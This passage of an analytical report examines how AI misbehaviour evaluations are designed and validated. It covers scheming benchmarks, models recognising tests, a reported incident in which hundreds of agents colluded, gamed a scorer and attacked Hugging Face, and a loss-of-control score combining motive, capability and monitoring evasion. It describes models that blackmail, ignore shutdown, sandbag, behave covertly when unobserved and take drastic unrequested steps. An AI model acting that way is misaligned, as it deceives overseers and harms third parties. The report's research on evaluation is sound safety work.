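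They also object that many studies lack a suitable control. Suppose a model is told to finish a set of problems and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working. To check whether this is self-preservation, a study could tell the model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavered in the same way, the simpler explanation would be that models handle contradictory instructions inconsistently.

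The dessert test would help explain the behaviour and predict where else it might appear, but the behaviour could be harmful whatever its cause. A maintenance agent that ignores a shutdown command out of confusion can do as much damage that night as one that ignores it to avoid being shut down.

Summerfield and colleagues' comparison with actors has a similar limit, because deployed models also have roles. They argue that a model's conduct in a fictional role reveals little about its conduct outside that role, just as an actor who plays a gangster on stage doesn't become one at home. But when the contractor's instructions tell the model to act as a maintenance agent, it deletes real files in that role.

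Summerfield and colleagues also address the likely objection that a single striking example is enough when the concern is the worst case. They reply that a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and only a repeated pattern can distinguish the two. They concede that AI models, unlike chimpanzees, improve every few months, so a study that waited for every possible control could come too late to be useful.

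Another objection is that the ability to scheme is dangerous whether or not the model is inclined to scheme. One reply is that the ability alone does create some risk, but of a different order, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. This reply works for the maintenance agent but not for the ransomware group, whose members want a model that does whatever they tell it.

### What happens in more natural versions?

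Summerfield and colleagues said that nobody knew whether the blackmail would have occurred in a less contrived scenario. Work published in 2026 partly answers this question for other kinds of misbehaviour.

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios for *SchemeArena* in which they could vary a long-term goal, pressure, hints and oversight separately. They designed each immediate task so that the agent could complete it without scheming, which should avoid the forced choice. Across five models, adding an explicit long-term goal increased scheming the most. Hints mainly helped the models turn plans into actions. The models sometimes schemed even with all four factors off.

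Those rates don't show how common scheming is, because the team kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in it. If evaluators generate 4,000 scenarios and keep the 400 that produce scheming, a 50 per cent rate among the 400 could mean a rate as low as 5 per cent among all 4,000. The filter may also exaggerate the effect of the long-term goal, because the team chose the scenarios while that goal and a light hint were switched on. Some of the forced choice may remain too. When people rated 40 of the scenarios from 1 to 4, they gave the environments 3.83 for plausibility but only 2.70 for whether the agent could complete the task.

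AISI got a very different result using a more ordinary setting. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) asked models to act as research assistants inside an AI company. They varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the model worked alone, and whether the research would change or replace the model itself. The last factor resembles the threat to the maintenance agent.

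Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of four models from 2025. An automated grader flagged some possible cases, but human reviewers checked a sample and judged every case in it a false alarm. Two of the models often refused the work openly instead. So a threat of replacement doesn't reliably lead to sabotage when a model has a normal task and can refuse it. But the researchers caution that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught, and their scenarios could miss that.

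The same work shows how easily an evaluator can add hints by accident. Another AI model ran the scenarios, with instructions to look for misalignment. It sometimes changed the harmless task of improving a model's performance in mathematics into one about training models to solve pupils' homework instead of teaching them, and the tested models sometimes refused that version. Souly and colleagues had to remove the instruction to look for misalignment from some runs to find out how models responded to the ordinary task.

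### Can models tell when evaluators are testing them?

Even a realistic scenario can fail to be informative if the model recognises it as a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each company's family of closed models.

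Models sometimes mention, without being asked, that they might be in a test. According to Li and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of one set of scheming tests. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. But more capable models don't always do this more often. In AISI's research-assistant scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 36.3 per cent of cases when it reasoned before answering, while an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 did so in only 17.1 per cent.

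Counting how often a model mentions being tested probably underestimates how often it recognises a test, because it may do so without saying so. Asking the model directly probably overestimates this, because the question makes it consider something it might otherwise have ignored. Summerfield and colleagues add that sorting other conversations isn't the same as recognising one's own situation. The sorting scores also depend on style. Li and colleagues found that 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like the real records seemed came from which model had written them.

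The source of the suspicion matters too. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the environment (fake-looking files, for example) from suspicion caused by the task. When AISI ran ordinary programming tasks in its improved imitation environment, the best model could distinguish them from real use only 62 per cent of the time, and most models did worse than chance. The models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, which suggests that most of the remaining suspicion came from the task and that more realistic files would not remove it.

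A result may still be informative if the task itself makes the model suspect a test. A real maintenance agent that found an email about its replacement next to evidence of a cover-up might well suspect a test too, so a test that provokes the same suspicion would be a fair imitation of that situation. Clues that appear only in the test, such as a hospital with four employees, are a greater concern for the evaluator.

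### Does recognising a test change the result?

Suppose the maintenance agent recognises the test in 80 per cent of runs and behaves well in all of those, but deletes the backups in 10 per cent of the remaining runs. The evaluator would record a failure rate of 2 per cent. In real use, if the agent never suspected a test, the rate would be 10 per cent.

The better way to measure this effect is to change the model's awareness of being tested while keeping the scenario the same. Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't isn't enough, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, the strangest scenarios may also offer the most obvious temptation.

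In a study published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, altered how models reasoned about their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being in an evaluation. At least for the models in that study, an evaluation that found no covert behaviour overstated how well they would behave unobserved.

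Later findings are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. In another, the size and direction of the effect varied by model. A third found that learning about evaluations in training may make models behave more safely even when they never mention a test.

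Awareness of being tested can improve a model's behaviour, but Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave *worse* because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Evaluators therefore need to establish whether awareness improves or worsens each model's behaviour before treating its measured rate of harm as a minimum or a maximum.

### Making the test more lifelike

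Evaluators have tried several ways to make tests harder for models to recognize. One is to start from records of real use, which can make models suspect a test about as often as they do in ordinary use. But few real records contain the rare combination that a composite scenario is about. Another method, which Anthropic recommended in November 2026 according to Business Standard, is to have an AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model says instead of following a fixed script.

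Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) took that approach further in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents the scenario and plays both the user and the computer. The auditor drafted several versions of each move before making it. A copy of the tested model criticised whatever looked artificial, the auditor revised its drafts, and the copy chose the version most like real use.

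To measure realism, they showed the tested model a finished test beside a record of real use and asked which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the test about half the time:

| Tested model | Test judged more realistic, before | After | Change in concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
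| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

All four models could still usually pick out the test. Even when Ahlqvist and colleagues recreated routine programming sessions with nothing dangerous in them, no single method reached 20 per cent for either Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

The last column is more relevant to contrivance. The lifelike scenarios became less blatant and more gradual for every model, but the models responded differently. GPT-5.5's worst scores in the original tests came largely from drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when the scenario combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to turn to. The lifelike scenarios never combined all three, and in them GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels.

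Sonnet 4.6 refused when the original scenarios stated the harm openly. In the realistic ones, it often went along with harm that arose during routine work at the request of someone who seemed to have authority, sometimes after it had identified the problem in its reasoning. A contrived scenario can therefore hide a harmful propensity as well as falsely suggest one.

By contrast, Ahlqvist and colleagues report from Google DeepMind's work on its own agents that more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero in Gram, a similar auditing system for Gemini agents. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results for Sonnet 4.6, because open sabotage may disappear without the nudges while quiet compliance becomes more common.

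Making a test more realistic can also move it away from its intended subject. For GPT-5.5, the score for staying on the intended subject fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The most realistic test of the maintenance agent would probably be an uneventful night of moving old log files, from which an evaluator would learn nothing about blackmail. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that realism still improved in the scenarios that stayed on subject, so evaluators can partly reconcile the two aims. But AI models produced all the scores, and people checked only the score for mentions of a test.

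### Seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, has most of the features that critics find contrived. OpenAI's first account of the incident didn't convey its scale. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, sent two staff members and a Redwood Research researcher to OpenAI for six days to investigate the agents' behaviour.

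Investigators found that about 1,200 agents, each in its own supposedly separate environment, had been using an unauthorised message board. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days. Earlier accounts had suggested that one or two agents were involved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a way to cheat on every task in the evaluation within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

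In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of isolated agents found one another, cooperated for days and attacked an outside company to get a better test score. An evaluator who had proposed this scenario in June would have had to defend every part of it. The attack surprised even one of its investigators, who called it a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

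How plausible a scenario seems depends partly on whether the person judging it has seen the logs of earlier agent behavior. The Hugging Face intrusion looked less far-fetched to anyone who knew what had preceded it. OpenAI's technical report describes agents using shared software infrastructure to communicate in May and compromising it in early July, which caused an outage. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

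The earlier behaviour also makes the forced choice look less artificial. According to one timeline cited by CSIS, the models that cheated in training had accidentally been given impossible tasks. A leading developer thus apparently created the same situation that test designers are often accused of rigging, in which a model can't finish its task by permitted means. The maintenance agent's contractor could easily do so too.

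The agents that attacked Hugging Face could have refused. At least one did, and described the activity as malicious, according to a passage that a reader quoted in a discussion of the *Brief independent investigation*. Although the agents were in a test, and devoted much of their effort to its scoring system, they broke into a real company.

### What does the incident prove about other scenarios?

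It shows that this combination of factors can occur, and that models can cause real damage without a researcher scripting the harmful route. It also weakens any argument that a scenario is implausible because it requires many agents to cooperate or requires a model to attack a third party for a trivial reward.

The incident doesn't give evaluators a rate they can use elsewhere. About 58 per cent of the agents on the message board joined the attack, but they were reading one another's messages, so their decisions weren't independent. Statistically, the incident is closer to one event than to 700. Nobody has published the number of comparable evaluations that ended without an attack either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test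 environments or faked results. Without the total number of runs, evaluators can't tell whether 44 is a lot, as it would be in ten thousand runs, or very few, as it would be in ten billion.

The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally, and says the models had reduced safeguards. A hospital would buy a different model, with its safeguards on. The agents were trying to obtain a score, so the incident is weak evidence about whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid replacement. It is better evidence for the maintenance-agent scenario, because that agent also has broad access and a task it can't finish properly.

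Hindsight makes the incident look like stronger evidence against sceptics than it is. Suppose evaluators had dismissed 100 independent scenarios as far-fetched. If each had a 1 per cent chance of happening, there would still be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would happen. If the evaluators had been badly wrong and each had a 20 per cent chance, at least one would almost certainly happen. So seeing a dismissed scenario come true favours the view that they were badly wrong by only about 1.6 to 1. If somebody had singled out that scenario beforehand, the ratio would be 20 to 1. This is a good reason for evaluators to publish the scenarios they reject, with a probability for each.

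### Should extreme scenarios need stronger evidence?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI agents acting together might seize much of the internet in as little as six months to a year by building a lasting botnet, a group of hijacked computers under one controller. Homeland Security Newswire applies the demand for extraordinary evidence to this warning. The article accepts that the warning deserves investigation but argues that threat modelling only explores what could happen, and that analysts then have to examine demonstrated capability, likelihood and consequence separately.

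The same test result can reasonably convince people that an attack on one hospital is a real danger but leave them doubtful about a takeover of the internet, if they considered the takeover much less likely to begin with. Suppose a result is 20 times as likely to appear if a scenario is a real danger as if it isn't. If evaluators initially considered the scenario 10 per cent likely to be a real danger, the result raises that probability to 69 per cent. If they initially considered it 0.01 per cent likely, the result raises the probability to only 0.2 per cent.

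The weak point in demanding stronger evidence for unlikely scenarios is the starting probability. Before July, many people would have given the Hugging Face attack a very low probability, with little data to support it. An evaluator who starts from 0.01 per cent because a scenario sounds like science fiction is relying on the same intuition that the incident called into question. The demand is most convincing when there is a reason for the low figure, such as a physical limit or a long record of failed attempts.

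How much evidence people need before acting also depends on how burdensome the action is. A 0.2 per cent chance of a disaster may justify better isolation for test environments, which is fairly cheap, without justifying a halt to AI development. Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers should assess evidence of scheming without regard to the stakes, because letting the stakes influence the assessment encourages groupthink. They are responding to the argument that catastrophic stakes justify counting almost anything as evidence of scheming. The stakes can still affect how cautious people should be once they have assessed the evidence.

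Evaluators can learn more about an extreme scenario before it happens in full. The Hugging Face incident demonstrated several parts of the botnet scenario, including the discovery of unknown software flaws, cooperation among hundreds of agents, and an attack that lasted for days. It didn't show agents spreading across much of the internet or keeping control while defenders everywhere tried to remove them. Evaluators could test small versions of both on a closed network with a live security team. The results would be better evidence about the botnet scenario than Amodei's authority or the strangeness of the idea.

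## How can a scenario design be validated?

Like the imitation hospital, a small botnet test on a closed network would produce a success rate even if it were poorly designed. To trust that rate, evaluators need to validate the test, which means gathering evidence that it measures what it is meant to measure and predicts what people use it to predict. Psychologists have the same problem with exams and personality tests. They distinguish several kinds of validity, and three matter most for the hospital scenario.

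A test has content validity if it covers the important parts of its subject. For example, if attackers have to reach a hospital's backups before they can extort it, a simulated network without backups leaves out a step that might have stopped them.

A test has construct validity if its score reflects what it is supposed to measure. Suppose the designers left an administrator's password in a text file, and the model used the password it found there to take over the network. The test still covers the right steps, but its score now measures how well the model searches files.

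A test has predictive validity if its score predicts something that happens later outside the test, such as how much a model helps real intruders. Concurrent validity, which is easier to show, means that the score agrees with another measure taken at about the same time, such as a second simulation. Prediction alone isn't enough to validate a test. Scores on a general knowledge quiz might predict hacking success well, because more capable models do better at both. But if a developer removed the hacking skill from an otherwise capable model, its quiz score would still wrongly predict success at hacking.

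### Seven checks on the hospital scenario

There is no agreed validation procedure, but evaluators could combine these checks:

| Check | What it can detect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts review the path | Missing, impossible or unnecessary steps | Several days from scarce specialists |
| Evaluators remove or vary each factor | Factors that have no effect, or the wrong effect | Hundreds of extra runs |
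| Evaluators change surface details | Results that depend on names, wording or layout | Little design work, but more runs |
| Known weak and strong models or people take the test | A score that doesn't follow skill | Cheap for models, expensive for people |
| A second team rebuilds the scenario | Results that depend on one team's unwritten choices | Nearly as much as the original |
| Evaluators backtest against past events | Predictions that the records contradict | Long work on incomplete records |
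| Evaluators state beforehand what would retire the scenario | Attempts to explain away a bad result | Almost nothing |

Experts give more useful reviews if they write down their own expected path before seeing the evaluators' version. Otherwise they may correct details without noticing that a step is missing. The hospital panel would need someone who has responded to ransomware attacks, someone who has run a hospital network and an emergency planner. Evaluators can also plant errors, as SaferAI did with its three altered estimates, to check how closely the reviewers are reading. Even a careful panel can judge the path only as a written description.

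Evaluators can test a design's explanation of the harm by removing the factors that are meant to cause it. Suppose a scenario is designed so that a maintenance agent deletes backups because it can't finish its task by permitted means. If evaluators make the permitted tool work, the deletions should almost stop. If they continue at the same rate, something else is causing them. Before the runs, evaluators should write down whether they expect each change to increase, decrease or not affect the rate of harm.

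Removing one factor at a time can miss factors that substitute for each other. Suppose a deadline or a threat of replacement alone would lead the agent to delete the backups in 40 per cent of runs, and combining them has no further effect. Removing either one leaves the rate at 40 per cent, so each looks irrelevant, even though removing both might cut the rate to 5 per cent.

For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 30 per cent, these comparisons need about 93 runs in each condition, or 558 runs for an original version and five variants. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy range costs $168, so 558 runs at that price would cost about $94,000. Testing all 32 combinations of five factors would cost about $500,000. A simple scenario with two imitation tools would cost far less.

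Changing the hospital's name or the order of its files should have little effect on a model's score. But giving PropensityBench's forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name sharply raised some models' scores. Such a jump can mean that the test is fragile or that the model really is sensitive to wording. Either way, evaluators should report the range of results across versions instead of a single rate.

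Zero Energy clearly separated GPT-5.6 Sol from two newer models, so it has already passed one version of the comparison between weak and strong models. For people, evaluators could compare ten students with ten professional penetration testers, who break into networks with the owners' permission. At 20 hours each, that would take 400 hours. If the professionals did no better, the score would be measuring something other than professional skill. A trial with novices alone, like the virology one, can't provide this comparison. Evaluators should also include a model that is strong in general but poor at hacking, since the test might otherwise measure only general ability.

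The second team should work from the written description, without the first team's code. If the same model succeeds in 60 per cent of runs on one version and 15 per cent on the other, the description is missing something important, though nobody yet knows which version is closer to a real hospital. Few evaluators could afford to rebuild a whole range like Zero Energy, but a second team could rebuild only the hardest step for much less.

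For backtesting, evaluators need records they didn't use to build the scenario. They might set the baseline from attacks up to 2024, then predict how many hospitals lost their networks in 2025. For harm by the model itself, they could give the maintenance-agent scenario to a model that has already misbehaved in the real world. If the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face behaved perfectly in it, the scenario would be missing some condition that mattered. OpenAI would have to run that test itself if the model remained internal.

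Evaluators might adopt a retirement rule under which they drop the hospital scenario if professionals don't beat students by at least 20 percentage points, or if the two teams' results differ by more than 30 points. Without such a rule, they can explain away a bad result afterwards by blaming, for example, tired professionals or a careless second team. An evaluator with little money should start with the retirement rule, the surface changes and the comparison of models, since these need no new network or human participants.

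### A score that multiplies motive, capability and evasion

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to validate a composite design by checking whether short tests of separate factors predict failures in longer scenarios. The team, led from Tsinghua University in Beijing, started from theories in psychology and criminology that explain harmful conduct by a combination of motive, ability and weak control. It divided these into 13 aspects:

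| Factor | Aspects |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias towards AI, sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety) |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, cyber capability, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), deception, persuasion, sabotage |

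The team measured the aspects with 29 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. It averaged the tasks within each aspect and the aspects within each factor, then multiplied the three factor scores:

$$\text{LoC} = M \times C \times E$$

The loss-of-control score (LoC) is the product of the scores for motive ($M$), capability ($C$) and evasion ($E$). Multiplying them reflects the assumption that all three have to be present. A model that scores 0.9 for both motive and capability but zero for evasion gets an overall score of zero.

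Huang and colleagues then built 20 scenarios, each combining one aspect from each factor. Five scenarios cover each of four behaviours: a model changing or extending itself without authorisation, a model undermining competing programs, a model hiding its aims behind apparently obedient work, and agents cooperating to get around limits. Each scenario has 20 cases that differ only in surface details, for a total of 400. A case counts as a failure if the model carries out the harmful act and a monitoring model misses it.

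For a particular scenario, the team can replace the factor averages with the scores for the three aspects that define it. Suppose the maintenance agent scores 0.4 for self-preservation, 0.7 for autonomy and 0.3 for deception. Multiplying these gives a scenario score of 0.084. This is an index for comparing models and scenarios, not an 8.4 per cent chance of failure.

The 13 models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and five of Alibaba's Qwen models. Their overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84. Across individual model-scenario pairs, it was 0.57. The score therefore accounts for about 71 per cent of the variation between models but only about a third of the variation between pairs, so it is better at identifying worrying models than at predicting which scenario a given model will fail.

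The separate factor scores are also informative. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed less often. On average, models scored 0.71 for situational awareness but only 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotage, so their ability to recognise monitoring was much greater than their inclination or ability to act against it. In three Qwen models, turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the motive score by 18 to 33 per cent.

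### How much does a correlation of 0.84 prove?

With 13 models, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.95. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the models as independent and five of them come from one family. The 0.57 figure comes from 260 pairings of the same 13 models and 20 scenarios, which provide less information than 260 independent observations would.

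The result is more informative because the tasks differ from the scenarios. Of the 29 tasks, 22 are questions or conversations, while the scenarios give the model tools and a longer job to do. Answers to questions might not have predicted conduct in a simulated workplace. If they do, developers could use the tasks, which take fewer resources to run, to decide which models need to be tested in the scenarios.

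However, the scenarios and the score come from the same scheme, because Huang and colleagues built the scenarios from the aspects they had chosen. Some of the tasks also closely resemble the outcome they are supposed to predict. To measure sabotage, for example, the team gave models a risky task and a way to interfere with monitoring, then measured how often the models evaded monitoring, which is already close to the definition of a failure. The correlation shows that the parts of the scheme are consistent with one another, which is a form of concurrent validity, but it doesn't show that the scheme includes the conditions behind real losses of control.

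The scenarios also cover a small part of the scheme. Five motives, three capabilities and five forms of evasion give 75 possible combinations. The 20 scenarios cover only 17 of them, because three combinations appear twice. None of the scenarios uses situational awareness as its form of evasion, although it makes up a fifth of every model's evasion score.

The repeated combinations allow another test that takes little extra work. The score predicts the same result for both scenarios in each pair, because they share all three aspects. If a model often failed one and seldom failed the other, the setting would matter in ways the three aspects don't capture.

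Obedience may explain part of the correlation. Some of the team's published instructions appear to invite the risky act, and in one case they seem to include it among the model's duties. A model could fail such a case simply by doing as it was told. Anthropic's blackmail scenario, by contrast, put the model under pressure but didn't tell it to blackmail anyone. Because the sabotage tasks also give the model a strategy to follow, an obedient model could score high on both the predictor and the outcome. Its failures would still matter for a scenario in which a ransomware group wants a compliant assistant, but they would be poor evidence about what the maintenance agent does unprompted. Evaluators could test for obedience by running the same cases with neutral instructions.

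It is also unclear whether every task measures what its name suggests. One of the two curiosity tasks counts how often a model asks for clarification of ambiguous requests, and asking more questions raises its motive score. But in a hospital, an agent that asks which files it may delete is usually safer than one that doesn't ask.

GPT-4.1 served as both the monitor and the judge of whether the harmful act had happened. Unlike the monitor, the judge was told what to look for and could inspect the system afterwards. But if both missed the same kind of harm, the case would count as safe. Human checks on a sample of cases would show how often this happens.

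The biggest gap is that Huang and colleagues don't report how well simpler measures, such as capability alone, motive alone or the sum of the three factors, would have predicted the failures. They argue that capability alone doesn't explain the risk, and the contrast between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro supports them. But if evasion alone had a correlation of 0.83, the other two factors would add very little.

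Nor does the study show that multiplying works better than adding. The two formulas often rank models in the same order. To separate them, evaluators need models like these:

| | Motive | Capability | Evasion | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.08 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.9 | 0.25 |

The two models are equally dangerous by the sum, but B is about three times as dangerous as A by the product. If A and B failed equally often, the case for multiplying would be weak.

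### What happened when the team changed the factors?

Huang and colleagues also intervened on one model, Qwen3.5-27B, which is better evidence about causes than a correlation. They trained it against the motives on which it scored worst, and separately told the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect:

| Change | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Training against the highest-scoring motive | 28% |
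| Training against the three motives that scored above 0.3 | 25% |
| Training against all five motives | 25% |
| A better-informed monitor | 30% |
| Training against three motives, and a better-informed monitor | 22% |

Training against three motives worked as well as training against all five and did less damage to general ability. The average score on five ordinary benchmarks fell from 86.2 to 85.7 after training against three motives and to 83.5 after training against all five.

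These results fit the claim that motive matters, but they don't show how the factors combine. The combined failure rate would be 23.4 per cent if the effects of the two interventions multiplied and 23 per cent if they added. The observed 22 per cent is close to both. The training might also have made the model more cautious in general. A control with the same amount of ordinary safety training would show whether targeting particular motives made the difference.

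The benefit of the better-informed monitor is less certain. Failures fell by 11 percentage points in the scenarios about competing programs and by 5 in those about cooperating agents, but the average over all four groups fell by only 2, so the rates in the other two groups must have risen by about 4 points on average. Looking for one kind of evasion may make a monitor more likely to miss others, or the differences may be due to chance.

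A stronger test of the score would use models and a scenario from outside the original study. In AISI's simulation, GPT-5.5 never completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did, and GPT-6 Astra did so more often. Huang and colleagues could calculate their score for all three models and check whether it puts them in the same order. This would be only a start, because three models have a one in six chance of being ordered correctly by luck.

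### Validation without a catastrophe to check against

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against flood records. Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that models of catastrophic AI risk can't be checked this way, because the events haven't happened and near misses are poorly documented. A risk model can't be shown to be valid until it has been tested against real outcomes, but its purpose is to help people avoid those outcomes. The experts didn't resolve this problem, but they identified several partial checks.

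Sensitivity analysis varies one input at a time to show which errors matter, as in the comparison of ransom-payment rates for small firms. If the estimated harm from a hospital attack ranges from trivial to catastrophic across the plausible values of one input, a single figure would be misleading.

Another check uses Shapley values, which divide a result among its causes by averaging each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. Suppose AI doubles the number of attacks and triples their chance of success, so that harm rises from 1 unit to 6. The extra attacks contribute 1 unit if they are added first and 3 if they are added second, for an average of 2. The higher chance of success contributes the other 3 of the 5 extra units. The risk model is at least internally stable if the causes stay in the same order of importance when different groups of experts supply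 different inputs.

Both checks can reveal a fragile calculation, but not a false premise in the scenario. To find false premises, Jackson and colleagues favour testing parts of a risk model with controlled experiments, which they consider underexplored. If the model assumes that AI doubles a novice's chance of gaining administrator rights, a trial with and without AI can check that number. This approach suits the hospital scenario well because nobody has to simulate the whole attack or wait for a real one.

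Another suggestion is to compare several risk models that make different assumptions. Two models' estimates of yearly damage might differ tenfold, but both might predict that protecting backups helps more than training staff, which may be all a hospital needs to know. Agreement is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same incident records and catalogue of attacks, because they could share an error.

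The workshop treated tracking assumptions as a more manageable problem. The maintainers of a risk model would record the assumption behind each number, the supporting evidence and their confidence. They could then use new threat reports, incident databases and logs of how attackers use AI services to identify assumptions that no longer hold. For example, the hospital scenario might include the assumption that criminals need a person to help when the model gets stuck. If evidence emerged of a group running whole attacks unattended, the maintainers should review that assumption and every estimate that depends on it.

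Participants didn't agree on how often to update risk models, but they generally thought updates should happen in response to events, not just on a schedule. These events include the arrival of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, a new test result or a failed assumption. Updating in response to events requires someone with both access to the information and the authority to act on it. A hospital may know how an attack unfolded, but only the AI company can see what the attackers asked its model to do.

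### What Europe requires, and what developers promise

The EU Code of Practice gives developers a reason to do some of this work because it asks signatories for scenarios and risk estimates. Its safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), says that signatories will often need to use at least the state of the art to carry out its measures, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. But there is no agreement on what the state of the art is, so developers also lack an agreed definition of a validated scenario.

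Developers don't have to follow the Code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they can show compliance with the AI Act in other suitable ways, and the European Commission could enforce the rules from August 2, 2026, for instance by requesting information, demanding access to a model or recalling it. The reference to the state of the art could make the duty stricter. If several developers began removing factors one by one and publishing the results, a competitor that never did so would find it harder to claim that its methods were up to date.

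Developers promised little of this in the policies SaferAI examined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18 per cent. On risk modelling, Meta scored 41 per cent, xAI 31 per cent, and the other ten between 4 and 29 per cent.

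Meta and xAI led because they published concrete scenarios or causal paths. One of Meta's scenarios, which is close to the hospital case, describes a model that automatically compromises a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, for example to hold it to ransom, and names a skill that would make this possible. No company published the probability or severity of its scenarios, so outsiders couldn't compare those judgements with later events. All 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less on using discoveries from adversarial testing to update their risk models.

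The reviewers singled out only Anthropic for mentioning outside validation of its threat models, and that validation concerned the security of the model itself. An outside validator might therefore check how thieves could steal the model without checking how criminals could use it against a hospital.

The review has its own limits. Stelling and colleagues read only the formal policies, so a company with careful but unpublished work would score badly, and one that broke its promises could score well. They checked whether a policy described a process, not whether the process was good. Some of the team also developed SaferAI's scenario method, and SaferAI helped one of the 12 companies, G42, write its policy. At least Anthropic's scores are out of date, because in February 2026 the company replaced the version of its policy that they assessed. The reviewers published the quotation and reasoning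 behind every score so that readers could check their judgement.

### How much of a scenario should evaluators publish?

Outsiders need to see a scenario to check it. Huang and colleagues published summaries of all 20 scenarios and excerpts from several runs, so readers can count the combinations tested and notice that some instructions invite the harmful act. Readers couldn't have found either problem if the paper had reported only the correlation of 0.84.

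Publishing a complete hospital scenario, with a realistic network, its weaknesses and a record of a successful attack, would be useful to criminals. Publication can also spoil the test, because later models may learn about the scenario in training and recognise it.

Participants in the workshop favoured tiered disclosure, in which everyone would see the general findings and trusted technical bodies would also see the detailed scenarios and numbers. They thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful to share than its exact numbers, which can be more sensitive and less applicable elsewhere.

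For the hospital scenario, a public version could name the type of attacker, the kind of target, the steps tested and the help the evaluators gave. It could also include the results of the validation checks and the retirement rule. An approved second team would receive the network plans and full instructions. The public could then judge whether the scenario resembles a real danger, but would have to trust the second team on whether the test contained hints or leftover passwords.

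That trust depends on who does the checking. Workshop participants objected to the same organisation helping a developer and later auditing it. Jackson and colleagues suggest studying random assignment of evaluators, since an auditor the developer can't choose has less reason to please it. Some participants wanted developers to produce the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge or extend them using their own information.

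Developers may also keep a scenario secret because publishing it could expose them to lawsuits or bad publicity, especially if they have no fix yet. Workshop participants discussed safe-harbour rules to protect companies that report such risks in good faith, and an independent body to receive the reports, modelled on NASA's reporting system for aviation safety. A hospital attack scenario could then reach the people who defend hospitals before its details were safe to publish.

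Evaluators can also prove that they didn't rewrite a secret design after seeing the results. Before the first run, they can publish a cryptographic hash of the confidential scenario, predictions and retirement rule. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Later, an approved reviewer can recompute the hash from the confidential material and check that it matches. This takes almost no effort and reveals nothing useful to an attacker, but it can't show that the original predictions were sensible.
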